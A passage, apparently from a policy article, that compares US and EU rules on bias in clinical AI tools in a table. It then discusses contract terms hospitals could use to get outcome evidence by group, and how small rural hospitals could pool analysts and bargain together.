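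| | Model properties | Process | Health outcomes by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule | No particular metric | Find tools that use protected characteristics and reduce the risk of discrimination | Not required |
| US certification, until HTI-5 takes effect | Disclose how the tool was tested and how it performs | Manage risks | Not required |
| US certification, under HTI-5 | No AI model card | No AI risk-management duty | Not required |
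| EU AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | State performance for particular groups where appropriate | Check data for bias, provide human oversight and monitor the product | Not required |

None of these rules requires anyone to show that a tool has narrowed a health disparity, or even that it hasn't widened one. A hospital that wants this evidence can still ask for it in a contract. For example, it could require the vendor to supply test results by group, export the score and flag for every patient, and let the hospital end the contract without a penalty if the tool proves harmful. A large hospital chain may be able to insist on such terms. A small rural hospital that depends on one supplier probably can't, and it may have no analyst to use the data. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that treat many poor or uninsured patients. Regional groups of these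 hospitals could also share an analyst and negotiate together, which would give them larger samples and more bargaining power.
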